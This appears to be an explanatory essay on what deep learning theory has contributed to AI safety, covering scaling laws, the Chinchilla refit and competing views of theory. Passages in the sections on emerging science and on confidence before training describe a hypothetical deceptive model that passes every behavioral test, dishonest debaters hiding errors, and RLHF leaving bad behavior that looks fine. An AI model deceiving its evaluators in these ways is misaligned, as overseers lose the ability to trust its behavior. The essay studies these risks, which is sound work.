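# What deep learning theory has contributed to AI alignment and safety practice

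## Deep learning theory, safety practice and what counts as influence

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains large neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots and software agents. Deep learning theory tries to explain or predict, using mathematics or measured regularities, how these networks train and how they behave on new inputs. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety researchers have long hoped that the theory would help with alignment. Training produces a network's behavior, which nobody writes line by line, so an account of training should help developers predict how the network will behave.

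Researchers disagree about how far this hope has come true. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list rigorous foundations for safety work among the goals of a mature theory, but concede that developers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error. Some of the disagreement is about the facts, but much of it arises because people use the words "theory" and "contributed" to mean several different things.

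### How a network learns

Instead of writing exact instructions, as in ordinary programming, a machine learning developer writes a template with blanks, and a search procedure fills them in. *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* (Cotra, 2021) starts with a straight line, y = ax + b, which might predict ice cream sales from temperature. The blanks are the numbers a and b, called parameters, and each choice of them gives a different candidate model. A score called the loss measures how badly a candidate predicts the data.

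A neural network is the same kind of template with far more blanks. It takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, typically replaces any negative sum with zero, and passes the results to another round of weighted sums. The weights are the parameters. Cotra's small teaching example has ten of them, and the largest networks in regular use when she wrote had hundreds of billions.

For a straight line, a formula gives the best a and b directly. No such formula exists for a network, so developers use gradient descent. They begin with random weights. For each weight they calculate how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly while the others stayed put; the full list of these rates of change is the gradient. Then they move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. In symbols:

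θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Simon and colleagues point out that the developer knows the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, and can record every weight at every step. The outcome is still hard to predict because billions of weights interact with each other and with data that nobody knows how to characterize.

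Developers train a language model in more than one stage. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is unreliable as an assistant, so developers train it further to act as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people judge the model's answers, and developers train it to produce answers that people judge highly. Another AI model can do some of the judging, often using written principles. Developers also reward models for solving tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

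### Why low loss does not settle behavior

Suppose a training set has only two examples, one mapping input 0 to output 0 and the other mapping input 1 to output 1. The functions x, x² and x³ all achieve zero loss, but at input 2 they give 2, 4 and 8. Testing on more zeros and ones would not distinguish them. If a learning method reliably produces x, that is due to the method rather than the data. An inductive bias is this kind of tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. It is a major factor in generalization, which is how the trained model performs on inputs outside its training data.

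The point holds well beyond toy cases. The no-free-lunch theorem of 1996, which Simon and colleagues discuss, shows that no single learning strategy can generalize on completely arbitrary data, so deep learning must exploit some structure that real data share. The safety researcher Lawrence Chan (2026), in the discussion of his *Quick Paper Review*, brings up a 2016 experiment in which networks easily fit randomly assigned labels, where there is nothing to generalize. Since the same procedure can reach low loss by pure memorization, low loss can't explain why networks usually generalize.

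This ambiguity is more worrying in alignment. A model trained on human judgments can score well by giving true answers, or by giving answers that the judges believe are true. The two policies give the same answers wherever the judges can check. Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, grants in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that it can remove behavior that looks bad while leaving some that looks fine but is bad. Which policy training produces depends partly on inductive bias, and this is probably the plainest reason for a safety researcher to want a theory of deep learning.

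### Safety practice at the end of 2026

Safety practice is what researchers and companies do to make AI safe. At the end of 2026, much of it happens in the later stages of training, where developers use human and AI feedback to shape a model's behavior. Before a release, they test for dangerous abilities and for misbehavior such as deception or cheating on tasks. Automated monitors check AI agents' actions and, where possible, their written reasoning. Interpretability researchers examine models' internal computations, and some outside organizations run their own audits. Companies also publish policies that set safeguards for particular levels of ability or risk, and governments have begun to add legal duties.

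A developer can do nearly all of this without knowing why gradient descent finds the solutions it finds, because tests and monitors treat the model as finished. Theory may still have influenced these methods, but the fact that a method works doesn't show that it came from theory.

### Theorems, empirical laws and mechanisms

Three rather different kinds of result go by the name of theory, and they license different degrees of confidence.

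A theorem is a proved statement about an idealized network. Take the smallest possible deep network: two weights in a row, a and b, with no zeroing-out step, so that the output is abx. Let the correct answer be sx, where s is the strength of the relationship to be learned, and let the loss be ½(s − ab)². If a and b start out equal and small, and the steps are infinitely fine, the product u = ab follows the equation

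du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow while u is tiny, then fast, and it levels off as u approaches s. Doubling s roughly halves the time this takes, so the network learns strong relationships before weak ones. Simon and colleagues describe the general version, which Saxe and coauthors worked out in 2014. For suitable inputs and starting weights, the training of a large linear network of this kind splits into many independent equations like the one above, and the network learns the components of its task in order of strength. Real networks often learn simpler functions first, which resembles this result, but they break its assumptions, so the proof does not cover them.

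An empirical law is a regularity that researchers measure across many training runs. The best known are scaling laws, under which each doubling of model size, data or computing power lowers the loss by roughly the same proportion. Researchers found these laws by fitting curves to training results. According to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework can reliably predict the exponents of these curves in realistic settings. People can still use a curve without knowing why it holds, within the range where someone has checked it.

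Empirical laws are sometimes explained only after they are discovered. When researchers train a network by gradient descent on its whole dataset at once, the sharpest curvature of the loss typically climbs to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and hovers there. The value 2/η is easy to derive for a quadratic loss with curvature λ. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so once λ exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the one before. Theorists took longer to explain why training then hovers at the threshold instead of diverging, and their explanation depends on ways in which the real loss is not quadratic. They still have no quantitative explanation for why the curvature climbs in the first place in realistic networks.

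A mechanism is a working part that researchers find inside a trained network by experiment. An induction head, for example, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. If "Dr Okafor" appeared earlier in a letter, the head raises the odds of "Okafor" after the next "Dr". Researchers can test such a claim by disabling the part and checking whether the model gets worse at the task. The finding is then solid for the models they examined but more or less a conjecture for others.

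Not everyone would count mechanisms as theory. Simon and colleagues compare their own program to physics and the search for mechanisms, which they call still largely qualitative, to biology. The choice of definition strongly affects the verdict on theory. Chan argues that toy models of superposition, small networks built to show how a model can store more features than it has neurons, have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory. He notes that at least one leading AI company uses tools derived from them in production. These models are a success for theory under a broad definition but a point against it under Chan's narrower one. Because the broad definition is more generous to theory, anyone who uses it should say whether each result is a theorem, a law or a mechanism.

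### Levels of uptake

Social scientists have had a similar problem measuring the influence of their own work. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) surveyed Canadian scholars in six disciplines using a six-step scale: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. A shorter scale is enough for deep learning theory.

| Level | What has happened | Evidence it needs |
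|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Safety researchers cite the result or use its terms | Citations |
| Belief | Someone thinks differently because of it | A stated change of mind |
| Research method | Safety researchers work with a tool, measurement or experiment that came from it | The tool in use |
| Decision | Someone trains, releases or regulates a model differently because of it | A document in which the decision-maker gives the result as a reason |

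Landry and colleagues treat their ladder as cumulative, with each step building on the one below. That seems too strict here, since an engineer can use a tool every day without knowing anything about the theory behind it. Their survey also relied on researchers' reports of their own influence. Researchers are not the most neutral judges of that, so evidence from the people said to have used a result is worth more.

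Citations are weak evidence of influence. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 9,380 authors across many academic fields about 17,154 references in their own papers. Respondents rated 54% of the references as having had minor or very minor influence on their research choices. About two in five references came into the project only after its early stages, when the main choices had usually been made. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose only from 6.2% for a work with one citation to 20.6% for a work with 10,000. The survey covered papers from 2015 and did not focus on safety research, but there is no obvious reason to expect safety researchers to cite more sparingly.

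A stated change of mind is better evidence of influence, because it identifies a person, their earlier view and what changed it. But few people publish their reversals, so a lack of them is only weak evidence against influence. Even a sincere reversal may not affect what the person does next.

Documents behind decisions can cite research without showing how it affected the decision. Landry and colleagues distinguish instrumental use of research, where a study leads to a decision that would not have been made otherwise, from conceptual use, where it changes how people understand a problem without changing the decision. Practitioners can also use research symbolically, citing it to justify views they already hold. A company that quotes a scaling law in a policy may be using it in any of these three ways.

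### The counterfactual test

Telling them apart requires asking whether the same thing would have happened without the result. This idea is old and already appears in the definition of instrumental use. It is also in the citation survey, where authors were to choose the lowest rating if their paper would have been very similar without the reference. John Wentworth (2024), in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?*, applies it to science as a whole, arguing that a discoverer had little counterfactual impact if somebody else would have made the discovery shortly afterwards. He offers Claude Shannon's information theory as a possible example of large counterfactual impact, since he knows of nobody who came near its core ideas in the preceding twenty years.

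A commenter replying to Wentworth explains that such claims are hard to check because rivals who were close may never publish once someone beats them to it, so a discovery can look more solitary than it was. The commenter adds that a small head start can still be valuable if later discoveries depend on the earlier one. It is therefore usually more useful to estimate how much sooner a discovery came than to say only whether it would have happened anyway.

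RLHF is a training method rather than a theory, but the debate over its influence shows how much informed people can disagree about counterfactuals. Christiano holds that others would have developed it eventually, and that imitating good examples works nearly as well. In the comments under his post, Oliver Habryka objected that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had an effect comparable to some $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He added that the only other capabilities-focused lab to have built its own version was Anthropic, whose staff overlapped heavily with the original group. Christiano replied that such estimates need a huge correction for replaceability, and that the relevant question was how much investment had moved forward in time, and by how long. They came closer after finding that they had defined AI investment differently.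 Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Since two people who know this history well differ several-fold, precise counterfactual estimates for a theorem deserve suspicion. Rougher evidence can still help, such as whether a practice predates the theoretical result, or whether groups that ignored the theory ended up doing the same thing.

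Chan's own change of mind is a well-documented case of deep learning theory influencing what someone believes. In April 2026 he reviewed the paper by Simon and colleagues and doubted that the theory was of much use. Three days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* (2026), he partly reversed himself. Conversations and further reading had persuaded him that one line of work on very wide networks formed a real, cumulative tradition. That work had led to μP, a rule that lets developers tune training settings on a small network and carry them over to a large one. He also said he would now point mathematically minded newcomers to this work first.

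μP's influence does not extend to safety. A reader replied that μP mostly keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable size, and that it was hard to see any deep safety insight coming from it. Chan agreed that μP by itself is not relevant to safety, except that it steers people away from an unrealistic toy model, which he said they probably weren't using anyway. μP is a tool for efficient training, and even there it is doubtful how much credit the theory deserves, because Chan had noted in his original review that engineers could reach the same kind of rule by experiment, or with a simple toy model and none of the heavier mathematics.

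## Three views of what theory has contributed

People who know the same results disagree about how much those results have helped safety. Skeptics hold that practitioners have used very little deep learning theory and that safety improves through experiment. Simon and colleagues think that a science of deep learning is already emerging and useful. Others, mostly at research nonprofits, concede that theory has contributed little so far but argue that only theory can give anyone confidence in a superhuman system before it exists.

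### The case for experiment

In his *Quick Paper Review*, Chan describes pessimism about theory almost everywhere: among people who build AI systems, academics (including some former theorists), and independent safety researchers. He writes that independent researchers outside three or four groups gave up on a theory of deep learning long ago. This is one well-connected person's impression rather than a survey.

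The pessimism has a history. Classical learning theory offered guarantees about generalization, many of them of roughly this form, ignoring constants:

error on new data − error on training data ≤ √(C/n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and C is the capacity of the models, which is roughly the number of examples they can fit whatever the labels are. The guarantee is useful when C is small and n is large. But the 2016 experiment showed that ordinary networks can fit random labels, so C is about as large as n or larger. The bound is then at least 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), Chan says that this result arguably ended the classical approach, though he admits that the field was already struggling.

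Newer theorists ask different questions, and Chan's complaint about them is also different. He thinks their work mostly "retrodicts", meaning it explains regularities that experimenters had already found. Such an explanation can be correct, and even illuminating, but a developer who already knows the regularity gains little from it. Engineers have told him that academic theories of this kind did not help them with large language models.

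He adds that the new theory aims only to describe aggregate quantities such as the loss. Its proponents do not hope to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so the theory could not be used to audit one. For safety, this is probably his most damaging point, because an auditor has to tell a truthful model from one that merely convinces its judges, and the loss does not distinguish them.

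Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two safety researchers, had made a broader case for experiment in 2022, based on how machine learning progresses. They argued that the field advances when someone turns a vague aim into a measurable score and many groups compete to improve it. Their cautionary example was computer vision, which researchers in the 1980s treated as applied mathematics, working on geometry and optimization. By the 1990s they had largely completed the geometric analysis without solving vision. Neural networks trained on large image collections later did far better.

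Hendrycks and Woodside also think the phenomena are too fragile to support much theory. One way of scoring errors in predicted pixels used to work noticeably better than its main rival, but no longer does. Every few years a new method replaces most of the old ones, as BERT, a language model from 2018, did in language processing. Datasets and research communities outlast these changes, so they would rather see safety researchers build those.

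This argument works best where researchers can measure what matters. They can easily check whether an image classifier has named an object correctly, but it is much harder to score whether a model will behave well once nobody can check its work. The warning about upheavals has also lost some force, because the strongest systems at the end of 2026 are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves thought there was a reasonable chance of that.

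### The case that a science is emerging

Simon and colleagues call their science "learning mechanics," after the branches of physics that study motion, because training moves a network through the space of its possible weights. They want to predict average behavior accurately and have largely given up on worst-case guarantees like the bound above. They offer five lines of evidence that such a science is emerging.

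Their starting point is that some simplified networks have exact solutions. The two-weight network from the previous section, with output abx and target sx, has another property besides its growth curve. Write e = s − ab for the remaining error. When the steps are infinitely fine, gradient descent gives da/dt = eb and db/dt = ea, so

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a(eb) − 2b(ea) = 0.

The quantity a² − b² therefore stays constant during training, even as a and b change. This follows from a symmetry, since multiplying a by some number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Researchers first noticed conserved quantities like this one in linear networks, and later found that symmetries in realistic architectures produce similar ones. Ordinary training takes finite, noisy steps, so these quantities change slightly and predictably.

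The next line of evidence comes from infinite limits. Physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming infinitely many particles, and it still describes a real flask of gas. Theorists likewise let the number of layers, or of neurons in each layer, grow without bound, which often simplifies the equations. Many of them believe that a real network coarsely approximates an infinite one, as a grid of points approximates a continuous flow in a fluid simulation. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. They admit that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it, but they say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that developers could not get in any other way.

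Another group consists of simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws and the less famous neural collapse. Late in the training of a classifier, the network's internal representations of each class bunch tightly around their average, and the averages spread out symmetrically. With four classes, the averages form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Theorists later explained why this arrangement arises when the network is trained with a standard loss and a small penalty on large weights. The explanation seems to be a real success, and it is also what Chan means by retrodiction.

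Simon and colleagues also point to progress on hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. One rule is that if a developer doubles both the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples the network processes per step) and halves the number of steps, basic gradient descent often follows nearly the same path. Theorists recovered this rule by treating training as a random process in continuous time, and then argued that for a newer family of optimizers the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. Another example is the transfer of settings from small models to large ones.

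Their last piece of evidence is that different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also grow more similar to those of vision models. If theorists can explain what such systems share, they may not need a new theory for each one. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because Simon and colleagues also cite recent work in which the apparent convergence depended heavily on how researchers measured similarity.

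The safety benefits that Simon and colleagues claim are mostly in the future. They argue that regulators struggle to govern a technology nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the quantities worth regulating. Researchers could also use it to test the assumptions of interpretability research, such as the idea that a concept corresponds to a particular direction in a network's internal activity. And if humans are to oversee AI systems, they will need a theory they can follow. These hopes are sensible, but the uses that Simon and colleagues describe as already under way are for other purposes, such as allocating computing power, choosing settings, designing optimizers and tracing a model's outputs to its training data. They also concede that learning mechanics is further than interpretability from what they call model psychology, which covers a model's goals and personality.

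Simon makes a bolder claim about theory's practical value in the interview Imbue's *learning mechanics* (2026), published by the AI company that funds his research. He proposes widening "theory" to include the work of large teams inside AI companies that measure how each setting should change with scale. He says that when such a team finds an exponent close to 2, a theorist can often explain why. He also says that companies used hyperparameter transfer heavily in the era of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is hard to reconcile with what engineers told Chan.

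Marius Hobbhahn had earlier argued for a science of deep learning specifically on safety grounds. He meant an understanding of how and when networks learn particular concepts, with interpretability at its center. He imagined a model that is not deceptive and a deceptive one a hundred times larger. The larger model would pass every behavioral test, because a competent deceiver behaves well during testing. Developers would therefore need a way to predict deception from the architecture, data and training process, or to find it inside the model. He compared this with nuclear physics, where physicists can calculate roughly what a bomb will do without detonating it. He thought a verbal theory without equations would be enough if it predicted well.

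The science Hobbhahn proposed only partly overlaps with learning mechanics. He cited the question of how Adam, a popular optimizer, differs from plain gradient descent as an example of work only vaguely relevant to alignment. Simon and colleagues put almost the same question on their list of ten open problems. Researchers could therefore make a lot of progress on that list and still find Hobbhahn's deceptive model as hard to foresee as before. He also acknowledged weaknesses in his proposal, including that people had worked on generalization for a long time and still could not answer many basic questions about it.

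*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* explains why someone might accept those odds. It argues that the more a researcher assumes about future AI, the easier it is to show something, but the more likely the assumptions are to fail. It considers the assumption that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023 too strong. Agent foundations, a research tradition that studies idealized rational agents, assumes too little to make progress. The assumption that future systems will be neural networks lies in between.

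The essay's example of a question such research could settle is whether a small "core of intelligence" could suddenly make a model far more capable late in training. According to one hypothesis about scaling laws, networks learn many separate skills, starting with those that reduce the loss most. If that is right, such a jump is unlikely, since the network would have learned anything so useful early on. A commenter objected that the middle position may not hold for long, because values that survive the step from humans to neural networks would also have to survive the next step, to whatever kinds of AI those networks design.

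### The case for confidence before training

In his 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies mathematical theory to alignment, compares AI safety to the early history of steam power. Engineers improved steam engines by tinkering, and pressures rose. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich and killed ten people. A committee of the House of Commons recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. By Hoogland's account, it also asked for research into how efficiency varied with pressure and temperature. Within a few decades, engineers had thermodynamics and could understand why the engines worked. Hoogland compares safety valves to the guardrails on today's models and pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous abilities, and thinks AI still lacks an equivalent of thermodynamics.

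Hoogland thinks the missing science should explain how the choice of training data affects a model's behavior. He argues that every alignment technique in use is an ordinary training technique with different data. For example, developers use next-token prediction both for pretraining on internet text and for safety training on examples of helpful conduct. Alignment in practice therefore consists of choosing data, but developers do not know what a given choice will produce, because neither the loss nor a model's behavior in training determines how it will behave afterwards. He proposes starting with singular learning theory, a mathematical account of which solutions learning favors.

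The history of steam can support the skeptics too. Hendrycks and Woodside date the steam engine to 1695 and thermodynamics to 1824, and conclude that inventions often come before the theory that explains them. The committee's valves and tests also came before the theory, and presumably saved lives without it. But boilers burst one at a time, and the survivors could investigate. Alignment may not allow more than one attempt, according to Geoffrey Irving, who worked on early alignment research at OpenAI and DeepMind, in a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He gives some weight to experiments on current models, but thinks a superhuman system may behave differently from anything that researchers have tested.

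In June 2026 Irving and several colleagues launched a research nonprofit on this premise, first called Sequent and later renamed Resolution. Its founders came from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist. They aimed to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million. The founding post argues that before the companies train a superintelligent system, their experimental programs are unlikely to give anyone confidence that things will go well.

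Several nonprofits already work on the theory of alignment, but according to the post, none has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models. This admission is stronger evidence of a thin record than the same claim from a skeptic would be, because it comes from people who are raising money for theory.

Resolution looks for confidence in two places. One is a better, though incomplete, scientific understanding of deep learning. The other is the asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure brings the chance of unsafe behavior down to some tolerable level ε:

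Pr(unsafe behavior) ≤ ε, once training time and data are large enough.

Theorists have proved guarantees of this type for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not plan to try. Instead, it plans to prove that a method of supervision, such as debate between AI systems arguing opposing sides before a judge, works if certain assumptions about training hold. Engineers would then try to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. Confidence in the method would depend on whether the assumptions are nearly true, so even this approach cannot easily avoid relying on the unfinished science of deep learning.

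Irving gives two examples to explain why he distrusts current evidence. If a developer trains a Go program against a fixed, weak opponent for long enough, the program learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. Human supervisors may become the weak opponent as models surpass them. The second example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022, which had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. The usual remedy is to change the data or the algorithm and try again, which works only if the failure is visible and survivable.

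A theorist, by contrast, can write down a simplified superhuman system and ask whether a supervision method would work on it. Irving wants to give the companies results of the form "under this obstacle, one algorithm works and another fails", which they could try to reproduce on their own models. He says the future can also be studied by training the strongest models available or by designing small experiments that imitate a problem expected later. Resolution intends to use small experiments alongside theory.

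Irving's best example of an obstacle, however, came from an experiment. While at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people over physics problems, with a judge who did not know the answers. Dishonest debaters learned to hide an error in a long, complicated argument. Their honest opponents suspected an error but could not find it, and the judge could not tell whether there was one. Barnes had fixed earlier flaws in the rules but could not fix this one. Irving says the problem is easy to model theoretically, but nobody has a good solution. The experimenters found the problem first, and theory helped by explaining why stronger debaters might not make it go away.

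The obvious weakness of this position is that nobody can check a mathematical model of a superhuman system against the system itself until it exists. Resolution's founders partly concede this, since they expect their proofs to cover toy cases and say that an experiment could add confidence even to a formal proof. Irving grants that the companies' experimental approach might be enough, and wants people to pursue both approaches.

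### Where the views part

Part of the dispute is over what counts as theory. If the scaling teams inside AI companies are doing an early kind of theory, as Simon suggests, then theory already guides very large investments. Chan's denial that theory has helped with language models is limited to academic theory. Experiments can't settle a definition, but they can test whether mathematical explanation adds anything to a fitted curve. Simon and colleagues propose a demanding test, which is to predict the exponent of a scaling law from the data and the architecture before anyone measures it. If theorists could do that across realistic settings, there would be little reason to separate the law from the theory. As long as they explain exponents only after they are measured, most of the credit belongs to the people who ran the experiments. In a similar test for mechanisms, theorists would predict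 when a given mechanism will form, and experimenters would then look for it.

The camps also disagree about whether the famous results changed anyone's decisions. On hyperparameter transfer, Simon's and Chan's accounts are both second-hand and may describe different companies or different years. Records from the companies' training runs, or engineers willing to be named, could resolve this, but they would only show an effect on the cost of training. For safety, the evidence to look for is a document that cites a theoretical result as the reason for a decision, rather than the spread of terms such as "phase transition" among researchers.

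The hardest disagreement is over whether theory's limited contributions so far suggest that it will contribute little in the future. Simon and colleagues respond to the criticism that theory has failed for decades by noting that large, successful networks are recent, that far more people now study them, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. Chan partly reversed his position in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, in part because some predictions had held up in practice, but he still thinks a general explanation of why networks generalize is a long way off.

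A commenter on Chan's original review argued that if sophisticated theories of the learning process can't connect with the leading models, the missing piece is probably a theory of data. Chan replied that theory was also sophisticated in 2016, and its failure then did not show where to find a better one. He also questioned whether an adequate explanation has to exist. A run of confirmed predictions about large models would be strong evidence against his view. So would a safety method that passed its tests at one scale and then failed at a larger one in a way theorists had predicted. If theorists instead keep explaining old results while experimenters fix each new failure as it appears, the skeptics' forecast will look right.

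Simon and colleagues expect to solve their ten open problems within about a decade, whereas Irving thought in 2026 that superintelligence would most likely arrive in two or three years. If both are right, learning mechanics will mature too late to guide the first superhuman systems. Resolution is betting that AI can speed up the research enough to avoid this, but its founders say they are not confident that it will work in time.

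## Scaling laws and safety policies built on prediction

Scaling laws are perhaps the deep learning research result most likely to have influenced a safety decision. A developer who trusts these fitted curves can estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to train it. By 2023, at least one leading company had built part of its safety policy on the idea of predicting a model's performance before training it.

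### The formulas and their constants

The loss of a language model is usually the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this number falls along a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two are plentiful:

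L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into lists of numbers. D is the number of training tokens, and C is the computing power, or compute, in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, split as well as possible between model size and data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Because the exponents are so small, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The large constants depend on how the developer splits text into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

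"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that developers spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Several companies roughly followed this advice, training models of 175 to 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was a mistake. Developers normally shrink the size of the training steps as a run goes on. Kaplan's team had used one fixed schedule for every model, so a loss recorded partway through a run came from a model whose steps were still large. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule of their own. After training more than 400 models with better-matched schedules, Hoffmann and colleagues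 found that size and data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold budget. They also fitted a single formula to both:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite training.

The published constants for this formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the position and color of each dot in a published chart, then refitted the formula.

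| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over their data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers smaller. The same fault made the margin of error much too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a margin that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms from the same chart that the margin should have been more than forty times wider.

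The main advice still held, because Hoffmann's team had also estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in two ways that did not depend on the faulty fit. Anyone who relied on the formula alone would have used about 70 training tokens per parameter instead of the better figure of about 20. No one published a correction for two years, and in that time theorists trying to explain scaling used the faulty constants.

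### One extrapolation in numbers

Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and took about 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train. Training costs roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so the same budget would cover any N and D for which 6ND equals that number. The best choice is the one where a 1% increase in N would lower the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D:

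αA/N^α = βB/D^β

With the corrected constants, this gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues had in fact built almost exactly this model, called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula's predictions for the two models are:

Gopher: 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 ≈ 2.00

Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.97

Both figures are extrapolations in size, because none of the models used in the fit had more than about 16 billion parameters. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss, but its larger training set lowers it by more, leaving the total a little over 1% below Gopher's. Even with this small difference in loss, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60%. Most of the loss is irreducible, so a small change in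 the total can accompany a large change in what the model can do. This is a serious limitation for safety, because the formula does not predict which abilities the last 1% will bring.

### A theory of why the laws hold

The hypothesis that networks acquire separate skills in order of usefulness, which came up earlier as an argument against sudden jumps in intelligence, comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They call the skills quanta and assume that a network either has one or lacks it. They also assume that some skills are useful far more often than others, so that the k-th most useful one helps on a share of tokens proportional to

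k^−(α+1).

A network that has learned the first n skills still has extra loss wherever it needs a skill it hasn't learned. The shares for skills n + 1 onwards add up to a total proportional to n^−α, which is a power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^−α. With the exponent of 0.083 measured on Pythia, a family of public models, learning ten times as many skills would still leave a network with 83% of its avoidable loss, because the added skills are rarely needed.

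To show that this can happen, they built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each, the network sees a string of 100 bits and has to report whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. Some subtasks appear much more often than others, following a power law. Larger networks solved more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved quite abruptly, but the average over all 500 was a smooth curve.

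The evidence from real language is weaker. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which fits the theory only if most tokens draw on many skills at once. Michaud and colleagues also sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same internal mechanisms, and checked whether the group sizes followed the expected power law. They measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, where the theory predicts −1.08. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives their power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but in its model networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel.

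If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the theory also predicts that the data exponent is α/(1 + α), where α is the parameter exponent. The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the parameter exponent, but it is larger in the two best-known fits. Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but the measured value was 0.095. The corrected Hoffmann fit implies 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. This may be because the model treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks, whereas in practice a larger network also learns more from each example, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

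If the theory were right, a forecaster could estimate when a model will acquire a particular skill from how often that skill helps to predict the training text, and safety researchers badly want such forecasts. But the estimate would require measuring how often, for example, knowledge of a particular laboratory technique makes the next word of a web page easier to guess, and the theory does not provide that measurement.

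### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Anthropic brought the contrast between loss and abilities into policy discussions with *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). The paper argued that developers can forecast a model's average performance but not its specific abilities, just as forecasters can predict a season's average temperature but not the weather on a given day. Its best-known example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, a 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

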